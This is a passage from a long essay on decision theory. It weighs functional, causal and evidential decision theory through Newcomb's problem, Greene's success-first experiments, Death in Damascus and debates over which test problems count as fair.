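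FDT's defenders can more plausibly claim to be interested in the criterion of rational choice, because one criterion fits what they say. Garfinkel calls it R_UDT, after updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. Under R_UDT, an action is rational only if it would be chosen by the procedure that would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it consistently over a lifetime. This resembles the philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, under which an act is right only if it conforms to the set of rules with the best consequences. Garfinkel tentatively associates R_UDT with success-first decision theory, Preston Greene's name for theories justified by how well their followers do.

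R_UDT is a claim about what rational choice is, so it competes with R_CDT, but the winnings of one-boxers don't show which of the two is correct. They help to show which procedure is best, and therefore which acts R_UDT counts as rational. A believer in R_CDT accepts the same figures and uses them to decide whether to have the operation. Anyone who one-boxes because of R_UDT needs a further reason to think that an act is rational if the best procedure produces it.

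### Self-effacement and making things worse

One possible reason is that a correct standard shouldn't require the people who accept it to stop acting on it. A standard that does is *self-effacing*. The operation shows that R_CDT is self-effacing. R_UDT avoids the problem by definition, because it counts the best procedure's choices as rational, whatever that procedure is.

An opposing principle, which Garfinkel calls "Don't Make Things Worse", is that it isn't rational to take a decision that will definitely make things worse. MacAskill's version, Guaranteed Payoffs, requires an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act to choose the act with the best outcome for her. R_UDT violates both principles when the boxes are transparent, because it requires an agent who can see $1,001,000 to leave $1,000 behind. In MacAskill's example, the agent burns to death.

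The transparent boxes also suggest that no plausible standard can satisfy both principles. Suppose a standard requires the agent to take both boxes when she sees that both are full. On average, she ends up far poorer than someone who would leave the $1,000. If she could become such a person before the predictor studied her, the standard would require her to do so, provided it evaluated that earlier choice by its expected payoff, as CDT and EDT both would. It would then require her to become someone who later does what it forbids. A standard that instead requires her to leave the $1,000 requires her to make things worse.

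FDT's defender argued that self-effacement requires a follower of CDT to do more than adopt a few helpful rules of thumb. She has to abandon CDT even as her guide to which rules to adopt, or she will keep losing by CDT's own measure. Praising CDT may also do harm, because people who identify with it will find it harder to change. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* adds a result from a 2021 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who constructed a case in which a CDT agent facing a reliable predictor willingly takes a bet that loses money in expectation. All this counts heavily against P_CDT. Whether it also counts against R_CDT depends on how closely the two are tied, which is disputed.

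Garfinkel treats self-effacement as some evidence against R_CDT, but not much. Many people believe that utilitarianism is self-effacing, and few consider this enough to refute it. Garfinkel gives two reasons why utilitarian reasoning backfires: people calculate badly, and other people react badly to it. The first has no parallel in Newcomb's problem, where CDT's followers do worse even if they calculate perfectly, but the second does. A friend who stops confiding in someone because she weighs everyone's interests impartially is behaving rather like the predictor, since both respond to what sort of agent they are dealing with. This suggests that an agent can benefit from being different without being wrong about which act is best.

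FDT's defender objected that following the opposing principle, "Don't Make Things Worse," as a general policy makes things worse. Garfinkel replied that this only restates R_CDT's self-effacement, so it can't show which principle should give way. He considers "Don't Make Things Worse" the more important of the two, but concedes that he has only his intuition to support this. The defender pointed out that such intuitions vary with how one tells the story. People are more drawn to one-boxing if two-boxing earns $100 while one-boxing earns $100,000 and saves their child's life, and more drawn to two-boxing if they picture the money already in the boxes.

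Guaranteed Payoffs also settles less than it may appear to, because it doesn't apply to the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where one box is opaque. EDT can therefore satisfy it and still recommend taking one box. "Don't Make Things Worse" can apply to the ordinary problem if "worse" means worse than the other act would have been with the same contents in the box. One-boxing is then always $1,000 worse, but this reading holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, which FDT's defenders reject. The principle is a serious objection to FDT when the agent can see what she will get, but otherwise it adds nothing to the argument from dominance.

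The commenter ESRogs suggested giving up the search for a perfect standard. Perhaps no criterion of rightness can have every property people want from one, just as Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system of a certain kind can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. ESRogs asked what is left to argue about if everyone agrees that CDT never makes things worse and that UDT is the better general policy.

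Garfinkel answered that when people find that two properties they attribute to a thing conflict, they usually stop believing in one of the properties, not in the thing. Someone who thinks a politician is both incompetent and successfully carrying out an evil long-term plan will revise one of those beliefs rather than conclude that the politician doesn't exist. ESRogs replied that the politician's existence was never in doubt, whereas there is no particular reason to expect exactly one criterion to fit the idea of rationality. ESRogs has the stronger argument, because people can meet a politician, but they know the correct criterion of rightness only through the properties they expect it to have.

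### Whether any decision theory could be true

The disagreement between Garfinkel and ESRogs is partly about normative realism, the view that there are things people should do or believe. Anti-realists deny this. Some, called error theorists, hold that every claim about what someone should do is false. Others, called non-cognitivists, hold that such statements express attitudes and so are neither true nor false.

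If a decision theory is a claim about what an agent should do, a realist can say that one such theory is true, even if nobody knows which. Under anti-realism, no such theory is true. In *Realism and Rationality*, Garfinkel notes that many people in the same community as FDT's proponents describe themselves as anti-realists, which he finds hard to reconcile with the proponents' papers calling CDT and EDT incorrect. He compares these anti-realists to an atheist who enthusiastically follows debates about which god is the true one.

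In the comments on *Realism and Rationality*, Garfinkel asks three questions about Newcomb's problem, and nearly everyone agrees on the answers. An agent who takes one box is likely to receive a million dollars. She would have more if she took both boxes and their contents stayed the same. She would not have more if she had been born a two-boxer and everything else at the time of her birth had been the same. If there are no further facts about what she *should* do, Garfinkel doesn't see what the two sides could be disagreeing about.

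Yudkowsky's early writing suggests a way out, which is to define the rational action as the one that wins. Garfinkel replies with the example of a lottery ticket that costs one dollar and has a one-in-a-billion chance of paying a billion and one "win points". Buying it narrowly maximises expected winnings, but the buyer is almost certain to lose, so "do what wins" doesn't settle whether to buy it. Defining "should" as "maximises expected winnings" settles the question, but it makes "you should maximise expected winnings" true by definition, which leaves a cautious person who declines the ticket no way to disagree.

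ESRogs argues that anti-realists can still talk about what one should do. Einstein showed that there is no absolute simultaneity, but people still say that two things happened at the same time, and a physicist can make their meaning precise by adding a frame of reference. Talk of what one should do might similarly be shorthand for claims about consequences, attitudes and what the listener probably cares about. On this account, an agent could correctly say both that one-boxing is the better policy and that two-boxing is the better act once the boxes are full. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* likewise holds that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better.

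If no definition of rational choice is correct because there are no facts about what anyone should do, then it also isn't a fact that an agent should follow the theory that earns the most. Garfinkel makes a similar complaint about a series of essays that rejects "shoulds" and then advises readers to do what they want. People who doubt that any decision theory is true can still say that one-boxers usually end up richer when predictors are accurate, and an agent who wants to be rich can act on that. On the performance view, however, results are a *reason to prefer* one theory to another. This is also a normative claim, and it needs the same sort of defence as the definitional view.

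Realism raises difficulties for the definitional view too. FDT's defender asked Garfinkel what could make a principle like "Don't Make Things Worse" correct. If two alien species disagree about how many protons a carbon atom has, they can check, and if they disagree about whether pawns can move backwards, they can consult the rules of chess. Garfinkel thinks that claims about what people should do can't be reduced to facts of this kind, and he admits that this makes them mysterious. He also finds no good answer to the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that natural selection didn't favour accurate intuitions about what we should do, so we have little reason to expect ours to be accurate. If Street is right, Garfinkel's intuition about not making things worse is weak evidence for R_CDT, even if some decision theory is true.

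### The dispute in 2026

The argument revived in June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, in which Bentham's Bulldog separates the question of which decisions are wise from the questions of how to program an AI and which dispositions are useful. In one example, an agent has been awake for thirty years after a long sleep. While she slept, a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulated her to find out whether she would one day cut off her own leg for no benefit, and he woke her only if the answer was yes. FDT tells her to cut off the leg, because people disposed to do so are more likely to wake up. Bentham's Bulldog thinks she should ask whether cutting it off is rational now, when she is certainly awake.

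The critique also accuses FDT's defenders of begging the question when they say that FDT gets more utility. Suppose a reliable predictor blackmails only people who will pay him $100. Defenders of other theories can agree that it is better to be someone who refuses, and still think that someone he is already blackmailing should pay to avoid the ruin of her life. Anyone who infers from the benefit of being a refuser that refusing is rational needs an argument that it is rational to act on a beneficial disposition.

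That is a fair demand on someone who argues directly from the wealth of one-boxers to the rationality of one-boxing. But a believer in R_UDT can agree that decision theories are about wise decisions and still hold that the wise decision is the one the best procedure would make. Repeating what decision theory is about doesn't answer her. The argument against her has to rest on the example of the leg, which relies on the intuition that one shouldn't make things worse.

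Some readers of the critique also questioned the case for FDT. One asked why defenders allow a follower of CDT to improve her prospects by deciding to follow FDT, but not by binding herself in some other way. Another, who ranked EDT first, said it "seems like wishful thinking" to believe that a true theory of rationality can't conflict with itself over time. A third wondered whether some proponents recommend FDT strategically, since the best plan might be to praise one-boxing all one's life, practise it when little is at stake, and take both boxes the first time the stakes are high. This would work against a predictor who relies on reputation, but not against one who simulates the agent well enough to discover the plan.

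In an earlier round of the same dispute, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* also distinguished rational choices from useful dispositions. A reader proposed dropping the word "rational" and asking what real-world effects each side wants. If FDT makes people better off on average and CDT only lets them call themselves rational, the reader thought FDT was clearly better. But a two-boxer can say, without using the word, that there is $1,001,000 in front of her and she would like all of it. She wants to know what to do after the predictor has studied her and left, whereas the average is a fact about agents he has yet to study.

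*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (July 2026) proposes to accept the critics' charge and give FDT's project another name. It would keep "decision theory" for the study of which choices are rational, and use "commitment theory" for the study of how people should bind their future selves to choices that will be irrational when the time comes. The essay recommends one general commitment, which is to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer and leaves the visible $1,000 behind, as FDT recommends, but she needn't believe that either act is rational. The essay describes FDT's own framing as closer to the truth, but offers this one because critics may find it easier to accept.

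This would settle much of the dispute, since someone who accepts R_CDT can see why such a commitment is useful for predictions that people will make later. The commitment is harder to justify for predictions already made. The essay replies that almost nobody has been the subject of a prediction accurate enough for this to matter. In Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor has already studied the agent. If she hadn't made the commitment by then, R_CDT gives her no reason to apply it to the predictor's boxes.

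## Judging theories by success: what is varied and what is held fixed

The taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" is a short form of this argument:

1. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer, on average, than people who take both.
2. Anyone who understands the problem can foresee this.
3. CDT tells people to take both boxes.
4. So CDT leads its followers to choices that foreseeably leave them worse off than people who decide in some other way.
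5. A theory that does this is not an adequate theory of rational choice.

Two-boxers can accept the first four steps. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, who took both boxes, tells Erica that taking both would have made her $1,000 richer, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees, then asks why Chloe isn't rich. Both are right about the money. They disagree about step 5, so according to *Richness and rationality*, the argument doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

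### The reply that the predictor rewards irrationality

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis replied on behalf of two-boxers that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. The riches, he wrote, were "reserved for the irrational". He took the point from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which draws the moral that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to call them "pre-rewarded", because their irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

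He then asked whether one-boxers had to accept this moral too. Suppose the predictor used to leave a million when he expected the choice that CDT counts as irrational. He now announces that he will leave it when he expects the choice that EDT counts as irrational, and the agent believes him. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing becomes excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it and doesn't count it as irrational after all. The same contradiction arises if the choice is two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two acts equally, the predictor never leaves a million, but then two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and the acts aren't equal.

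No predictor could carry out this policy, so a follower of EDT can consistently deny that anyone gets rich from a foreseeable reward for irrationality. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff. The same reasoning applies to FDT whenever the prediction depends on the agent's decision function, because FDT then recommends whichever output the predictor has promised to reward. Lewis's reply therefore shows that two-boxers can consistently disregard the wealth of one-boxers, but it gives one-boxers no reason to do the same.

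Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, whether or not one-boxing is irrational. So the cruder reading some people give the reply, that the predictor rewards people *for* being irrational, is false. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that the choice the predictor pays for happens to be irrational. Someone who judges acts by their causal effects can say that, but Greene thinks she should then accept that rational people end up worse off, without blaming the predictor.

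Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point with "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make people who follow this rule rich, but nobody would think better of the rule, because following it leads to terrible choices in nearly every other problem. We can explain its success by saying that the problem rewards irrationality, because we have other grounds for thinking the rule irrational. Two-boxers can't assume that one-boxing is irrational to explain why one-boxers get more money, because that is what's in dispute.

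### Greene's experiments

Greene wants decision theorists to work like research pharmacists. A pharmacist changes the medicine (the independent variable) and sees what happens to the disease (the dependent variable), while controlling for everything else that might affect it. A decision theorist can do the same in thought, changing either the agent's act or decision theory and working out how much the agent gets of whatever she values.

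Greene models his approach on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, and if they pick at random they match half the time. Most people say "heads", so they match much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever the rationale behind it. Greene likewise wants to establish which theories succeed before looking for principles to explain why.

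The difficulty is that a decision problem describes what an agent *believes*, and her beliefs alone don't determine what she will earn. Greene deals with this in three steps:

1. Describe everything in the agent's outlook that bears on the decision, including her probabilities and her views about what causes what.
2. Imagine a situation in which that outlook is accurate. If she is 99% confident of something, its objective chance is 99%. Greene calls this an *experimental resolution* of the problem.
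3. Work out the average result for each act, or for each theory.

The second step makes explicit an assumption that people on both sides had already made, that the agent's confidence in the predictor is justified. Nozick says only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. The predictor could still be a fraud, in which case one-boxers wouldn't get rich, so anyone who says they do is making this assumption. Greene also assumes that the agent can reason without limit. He thinks blaming a theory for the effects of false beliefs would be as absurd as blaming a flu treatment for not curing people who only think they have flu.

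Some problems may have no experimental resolution, but Greene doesn't think this matters for the problems that have one. A person might need a special rule for choosing when she has no idea of the probabilities, but she shouldn't use it when she knows them.

He applies the method to a version of Newcomb's problem borrowed from James Joyce. On Friday a psychologist predicts whether you will accept a thousand-dollar bill, and he pays a million dollars into your bank account if he expects you to refuse. On Monday the psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you the bill. If the experimenter varies your act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, your bank balance from Friday stays the same, and accepting the bill leaves you exactly $1,000 richer. If she instead varies the theory you follow, starting early enough to affect the psychologist's prediction, the million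 is in the bank for most people whose theory recommends refusing and for few whose theory recommends accepting.

There is also an experiment for followers of EDT, which varies the act but leaves the prediction uncontrolled. It records how acts correlate with money, without asking what causes what. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the winners are:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
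|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Two boxes, by $1,000 | Two boxes, by $1,000 |
| The act | Only what is evidentially independent of the act | One box, by $979,000 | Two boxes, by $1,000 |
| The theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | One box, by $979,000 | One box, by $979,010 |

The experiments in the top and bottom rows both measure causal effects. Greene concludes that someone who thinks rationality is about causing good results can still favour one-boxing, and that treating Newcomb's problem as a dispute about how to define expected utility is a distraction. In his view, causal thinkers who one-box and those who two-box are varying different things, which would explain why they baffle each other. Frank Arntzenius, a defender of CDT, has called people who one-box with transparent boxes "insane", which would be true if they were trying to pick the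 act with the best effects.

### The smoking lesion and the termite letter

Varying the act and varying the theory sometimes give the same answer. In Greene's experimental resolution of the smoking lesion problem, some independent process gives the lesion to a certain share of the population. Changing a person's decision or her theory therefore affects whether she enjoys smoking but not whether she gets cancer, so both experiments favour smoking. Greene counts this as an advantage of his method, because it explains, without appealing to intuition, why she should smoke.

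The experiment that records only correlations seems to favour abstaining, since smokers die of cancer more often. Some defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that a person can notice her own craving for a cigarette, and that smoking then gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this and add, also in EDT's defence, that if everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They recommend that philosophers drop the problem.

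They do keep one argument from it, which is close to Greene's. A follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor studies her, just as she would undergo Garfinkel's operation. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because doing so wouldn't make her less likely to get cancer. So predictors and lesions are different by CDT's own standard.

They replace the smoking lesion with a blackmail case. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter. EDT tells her to pay, since paying would be proof that she has no termites. CDT and FDT tell her to refuse, because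 paying wouldn't get rid of any termites.

This case shows how badly a simple comparison of riches can go wrong. Among people holding the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so the payers could ask the refusers why they aren't rich. But the predictor sorted them before he posted anything. If *p* is the chance of termites, then over everyone the predictor might write to, the average losses are:

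- people whose theory says to pay: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000
- people whose theory says to refuse: *p* × $1,000,000

Refusing to pay does better when the decision theory is varied and whether there are termites is held fixed. Arguing that a theory is better because its followers end up richer therefore works only if the comparison holds the right things fixed.

### Death in Damascus

Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen which city to go to by perfectly predicting where she will be, and she survives only if she is in the other one. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, she values survival at $1,000.

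CDT's advice to her is unstable. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she is also 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so under CDT staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. But as she leans towards fleeing to Aleppo, she becomes more confident that Death will be there, and staying starts to look better. Joyce's solution is for her to keep revising her beliefs until the two options are equally good, which happens when she is 50.05% sure of staying, and he then permits either option.

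Greene finds that varying the act doesn't work well here, because the experimenter needs a fixed chance that Death is in Damascus, and that chance changes as the traveller deliberates. Varying the theory is easy. Everyone dies, but people whose theory recommends going to Aleppo die a dollar poorer, so the best theory recommends staying in Damascus, as FDT does.

The stakes are higher in a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Travel is free, but for $1 the traveller can buy a coin whose toss Death can't predict and use it to choose her city. Half the buyers survive, so followers of a theory that recommends buying the coin earn 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 on average, while followers of a theory that recommends against it all die and earn nothing.

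Yet Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT advise against buying the coin. If *q* is the traveller's probability that Death is in Damascus, CDT values going to Aleppo at *q* × $1,000 and staying in Damascus at (1 − *q*) × $1,000. At least one of these is always $500 or more, which is higher than the $499 value of buying the coin. The traveller knows that she will die without the coin, but CDT compares her options by varying her location while holding Death's fixed.

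Greene suggests a solution for CDT. If staying and fleeing are equally good, the agent must break the tie, so she is really choosing between a tiebreaker that Death can predict and one that he can't. The unpredictable one is less likely to send her to the city where Death is waiting. But Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of Joyce's procedure suggests that this won't help. CDT ignores any correlation between Death's location and a tiebreaker that doesn't cause it, so it gives her an even chance of escape with either tiebreaker, and she has no reason to spend the dollar on the unpredictable one.

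The coin is a stronger case against CDT than Newcomb's problem is, because two-boxers can't use Lewis's reply that the riches were reserved for the irrational. People who buy the coin live longer because they have made themselves hard to predict, not because anyone set out to reward them for buying it.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* adds a case that doesn't depend on how CDT handles unstable choices. The traveller can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If she dies there, she talks to the gods, which she values at $1,501, so dying on Olympus is worth a net $500 and surviving there is worth −$1. Dying in either city is worth nothing, and surviving in one is worth $1,000. Wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever she goes, so followers of a theory that favours climbing get $500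 and everyone else gets nothing. As in Newcomb's problem, varying the act and varying the theory give opposite answers.

### Why vary the theory?

Greene's method doesn't itself determine which experiment measures rationality, and he argues for that separately. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep a person from getting what she wants, but he finds it odd to say that her rationality can too. If we hold people's goals fixed and remove all differences in their abilities, beliefs and luck, those who still tend to do best should be the most rational. In Newcomb's problem, they are the people whose theory prescribes one-boxing.

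A causal decision theorist can accept almost all of this and ask what counts as luck. If two people walk up to their boxes and only one box is full, their luck seems to differ greatly. If they are given the same box instead, the two-boxer does better by $1,000. Greene doesn't count the contents as luck, because the agent's theory helped to bring them about, but Lewis would, because nothing the agent can choose now will affect them. Deciding who is right requires already knowing whether to judge the agent by her theory or by her act, so the appeal to luck can't settle that question.

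Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, also argues that his notion of rationality is useful for prediction and explanation. It lets us predict that rational people will be more successful than irrational people with equally accurate beliefs, and we can cite someone's irrationality to explain why she did badly. He also expects that, given enough time and a varied enough environment, people will move towards the theories that work. But Lewis could make the same predictions about wealth. He would say that one-boxers will get rich and that people may well come to imitate them, and he would not need to call them rational to say so.

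Greene's remaining argument concerns people with limited time and reasoning power. An act has the same effects however someone came to choose it, so varying the act can't show which way of thinking suits such people. To find that out, we have to vary the theory they use, and Greene would like to study ideal agents in the same way. Using one method for both would be tidier, but someone who takes CDT to be a standard for judging acts rather than a method for choosing them doesn't need the methods to match.

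Defenders of CDT also say that it leads to disaster only when people can't bind themselves. In Satan's Apple, a case by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Eve is offered an apple cut into infinitely many slices, and she will be expelled from Eden if she eats infinitely many of them. She is better off eating each slice, whatever she does about the others, so she eats them all and is expelled. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that her expulsion doesn't count against the theory she follows, because her trouble is that she can't commit herself to stopping. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and recommends rejecting it.

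Greene responds that an Eve who could bind herself would have one more act available, and so would face a different problem. In the problem she does face, taking each slice is the best choice at the time, yet the result is a disaster. Someone who cares only about the effects of acts should admit this, but anyone who concludes from it that Eve's theory is mistaken is already judging theories by their results.

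### Plans, resolutions and strategies

If varying the theory is the right experiment, the next task is to find a theory that does well in it. Greene tests three theories that philosophers proposed before FDT.

As Greene restates it, David Gauthier's idea is that if following a plan maximises expected utility at some time, the agent should perform the acts it involves later on. One-boxing is the best plan when evaluated before the predictor studies her, but two-boxing is the best plan when evaluated after he has left. Gauthier doesn't say when to evaluate the plan, so his proposal supports both answers. He later held that an agent should follow a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. Greene finds that this revision helps people who need others to believe their assurances, but not people who need others to believe their threats.

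Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution. If she learns about the predictor in advance, she resolves to one-box and gets rich. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she hears about the prediction only when she is already looking at the boxes. She has made no resolution, so under McClennen's theory she should take both. Bermúdez (2010) raises a different objection, that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but the agent has to act from another. The plan to one-box is obviously good beforehand, but she has to carry it out when the boxes are in front of her.

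Meacham avoids the need for a resolution by asking what the agent *would* have bound herself to do. His "cohesive decision theory" evaluates comprehensive strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem she could face. She should follow the one with the highest cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · u(wᵢ)

Here CS is a comprehensive strategy, the wᵢ are possible worlds, and u(wᵢ) is the utility of a world. The agent's initial credences, ic, are the probabilities she would assign before having any evidence at all. The colon stands for the link between a strategy and a world, and Meacham leaves open whether that link is causal or evidential. Since an agent may not know what her initial credences are, he also gives a version that averages over the possibilities, using her current credences cr:

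CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) · Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

Greene thinks a successful theory should recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. If the colon in Meacham's formula is read evidentially, his theory recommends not smoking. If it is read causally, the theory recommends smoking but has trouble with Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor made his prediction at noon on July 1, 2017. Binding oneself to one-box pays off before then and costs $1,000 afterwards. An agent with no evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has been made, and it is hard to see what probability she could give to either possibility.

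Even if she had a probability, Meacham's theory could give the wrong answer. Let *t* be her initial credence that the prediction is still to come, and suppose the predictor is almost perfect. Then a one-boxing strategy gains about $999,000 with probability *t* and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − *t*, so Meacham's theory recommends it only if *t* is greater than 0.001. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, *t* would have to be greater than 0.5. Yet someone who already follows a one-boxing theory when the prediction is made still gets about $2,000 instead of $1,000, whatever the value of *t*.

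In his 2013 dissertation, Greene proposed "inceptive maximization", on which an agent follows the plan that would have maximised expected value at the beginning. By 2018 he was suggesting that FDT might solve the problem with Meacham's theory, because FDT evaluates the outputs of the agent's decision function regardless of where she is in time. He left the question of whether FDT succeeds to further experiments.

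### A prediction made before the agent was born

One such experiment is a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born. Under FDT, she should still take one box. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes subjunctive dependence as "not time sensitive", so the prediction can depend on her decision function no matter how long ago the predictor made it.

Greene's experiments can't support that advice. They start when a person can first adopt a theory, and by then her choice of theory can't affect what is in the box. One-boxers will still be richer than two-boxers if the predictor was accurate. But Greene says that anyone who compares them is studying the "agent generator", or whatever produced these people, rather than how rational they are.

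The same response applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that everyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. Parents who expect a predictor to examine their plans for a child have an excellent reason to raise a one-boxer. That reason concerns what the parents should do, and the daughter can't use it in the same way because she arrives after the boxes have been filled or left empty.

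Suppose we run the experiment anyway, varying her theory and holding fixed everything it doesn't cause. The box now has the same contents whichever theory she adopts, so a theory that says to two-box earns $1,000 more than FDT. The old prediction plays the same role as the lesion in the smoking problem. If we follow Greene and leave this case out, FDT does exactly as well in the remaining versions of Newcomb's problem as a rival that one-boxes only when the agent's theory could have affected the prediction. Greene's kind of success is then a reason to prefer both theories to CDT, but not to prefer FDT to this rival, which is close to the son-of-CDT that a follower of CDT would choose to adopt.

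The difficulty extends beyond strange stories about births to a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason in exactly the same way, an example FDT's defenders often use. FDT recommends cooperating. But if the two people came to their theories independently, neither person's theory causes the other's behaviour. An experiment that varies one person's theory and holds the other person fixed favours defecting, by $1,000 with the payoffs Yudkowsky and Soares use.

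If success means the average payoff over many repetitions of a dilemma, one of the measures that MacAskill found in Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT's followers do well even when the predictions are very old. But an average with no controls can be misleading. If some gene made people both follow FDT and inherit fortunes, FDT's followers would be richer than everyone else, but that wouldn't be a reason to favor FDT. To exclude the effect of the gene, FDT's defenders have to say what the comparison holds fixed. If they hold fixed everything that the agent's theory doesn't cause, the old prediction stays fixed too, and two-boxing wins. They could let the prediction vary on the ground that it depends on the output of the agent's decision function. One-boxing would then win, but only someone who already accepted subjunctive dependence would agree that this was the right comparison.

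## Which problems count, and how much each one weighs

People who agree on what to vary and what to hold fixed must still choose which problems to use when comparing the theories. Newcomb's problem favours FDT over CDT by $979,000 if the prediction varies with the theory, but anyone can invent a problem that favours CDT, such as one in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to people who follow CDT and nothing to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem like this can be built against any theory, so no theory does best in all of them. They also think such problems are no evidence about which theory is better for making decisions. Their case for FDT therefore needs a rule that excludes the rigged problems but keeps the ones where FDT simply does badly.

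### Rules for excluding rigged problems

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why she takes one box. They would agree that he was treating her unfairly if he scanned her brain and punished her for following CDT. They claim that FDT appears to match or beat both of its rivals in every fair problem, and report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses.

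Greene has a similar condition. He calls a test of a theory *theory-extensional* if the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the theory the agent follows. A test in which a demon kills followers of CDT fails this condition. Greene thinks that counting the demon's victims against CDT would be like rejecting a flu treatment because someone had poisoned all the patients who received it. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he suspects that no theory does best in all the problems that meet the condition.

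Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, complain that CDT scores badly in many problems where a high score is possible. They don't say when to blame a low score on the problem rather than the theory, but their formal model suggests a test. They represent the agent as a program that outputs a policy (a rule saying what to do after each possible observation) and its environment as a program that computes the outcome. One could then call a problem fair if replacing the agent with any other program that outputs the same policy would not change the outcome.

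This substitution test is probably close to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Taken literally, their wording excludes the smoking lesion problem, where the outcome depends on the lesion, and the termite letter, where it depends on the termites. Yet they use both problems to argue that FDT is better than EDT. They presumably mean that the agent can affect the outcome only through what she does or would do.

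### Where the rules go wrong

Suppose a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who is going to take both boxes in a Newcomb's problem next week. He looks only at behaviour, so the problem counts under Greene's condition. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude it because the payment depends on what the agent does in a different problem. But that rule also excludes a problem in which a bank refuses someone a loan because she didn't repay the last one, even though nobody has rigged that problem.

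They could instead treat the two problems as one large problem. An agent who takes one box then gets $990,000 on average and nothing from the mind reader, while an agent who takes both gets $11,000 on average and the mind reader's million. Taking both boxes is better by $21,000, so an FDT agent who knew about the mind reader would take both. FDT therefore needn't miss out on the mind reader's million, but its advice about the boxes now depends on what other problems the agent expects to face.

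In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what "depends" means in the definition of fairness. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Defenders of CDT can also deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he considers it "tailored to FDT".

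The substitution test avoids this objection, since both sides can agree on whether two programs with the same outputs would get the same payoff. However, it admits at least one problem that FDT is bound to lose, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe in a footnote. Someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. The test admits this problem because the punishment depends only on what people do. But Fiona always does what her copy does, so she always loses, while followers of CDT or EDT might win.

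Yudkowsky and Soares consider this game unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with that of a CDT follower who has to act differently from a copy of *himself*. That comparison seems reasonable, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists. A problem like Fiona's can also arise without an adversary. For example, two people who reason in exactly the same way and want to avoid each other will keep choosing the same café unless they toss coins.

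A game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev is harder to classify. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, and can simulate the human perfectly. The human has heard that UDT is a very powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and expects the UDT player to adjust. The UDT player predicts this and writes 1, which is the best it can do against a 9.

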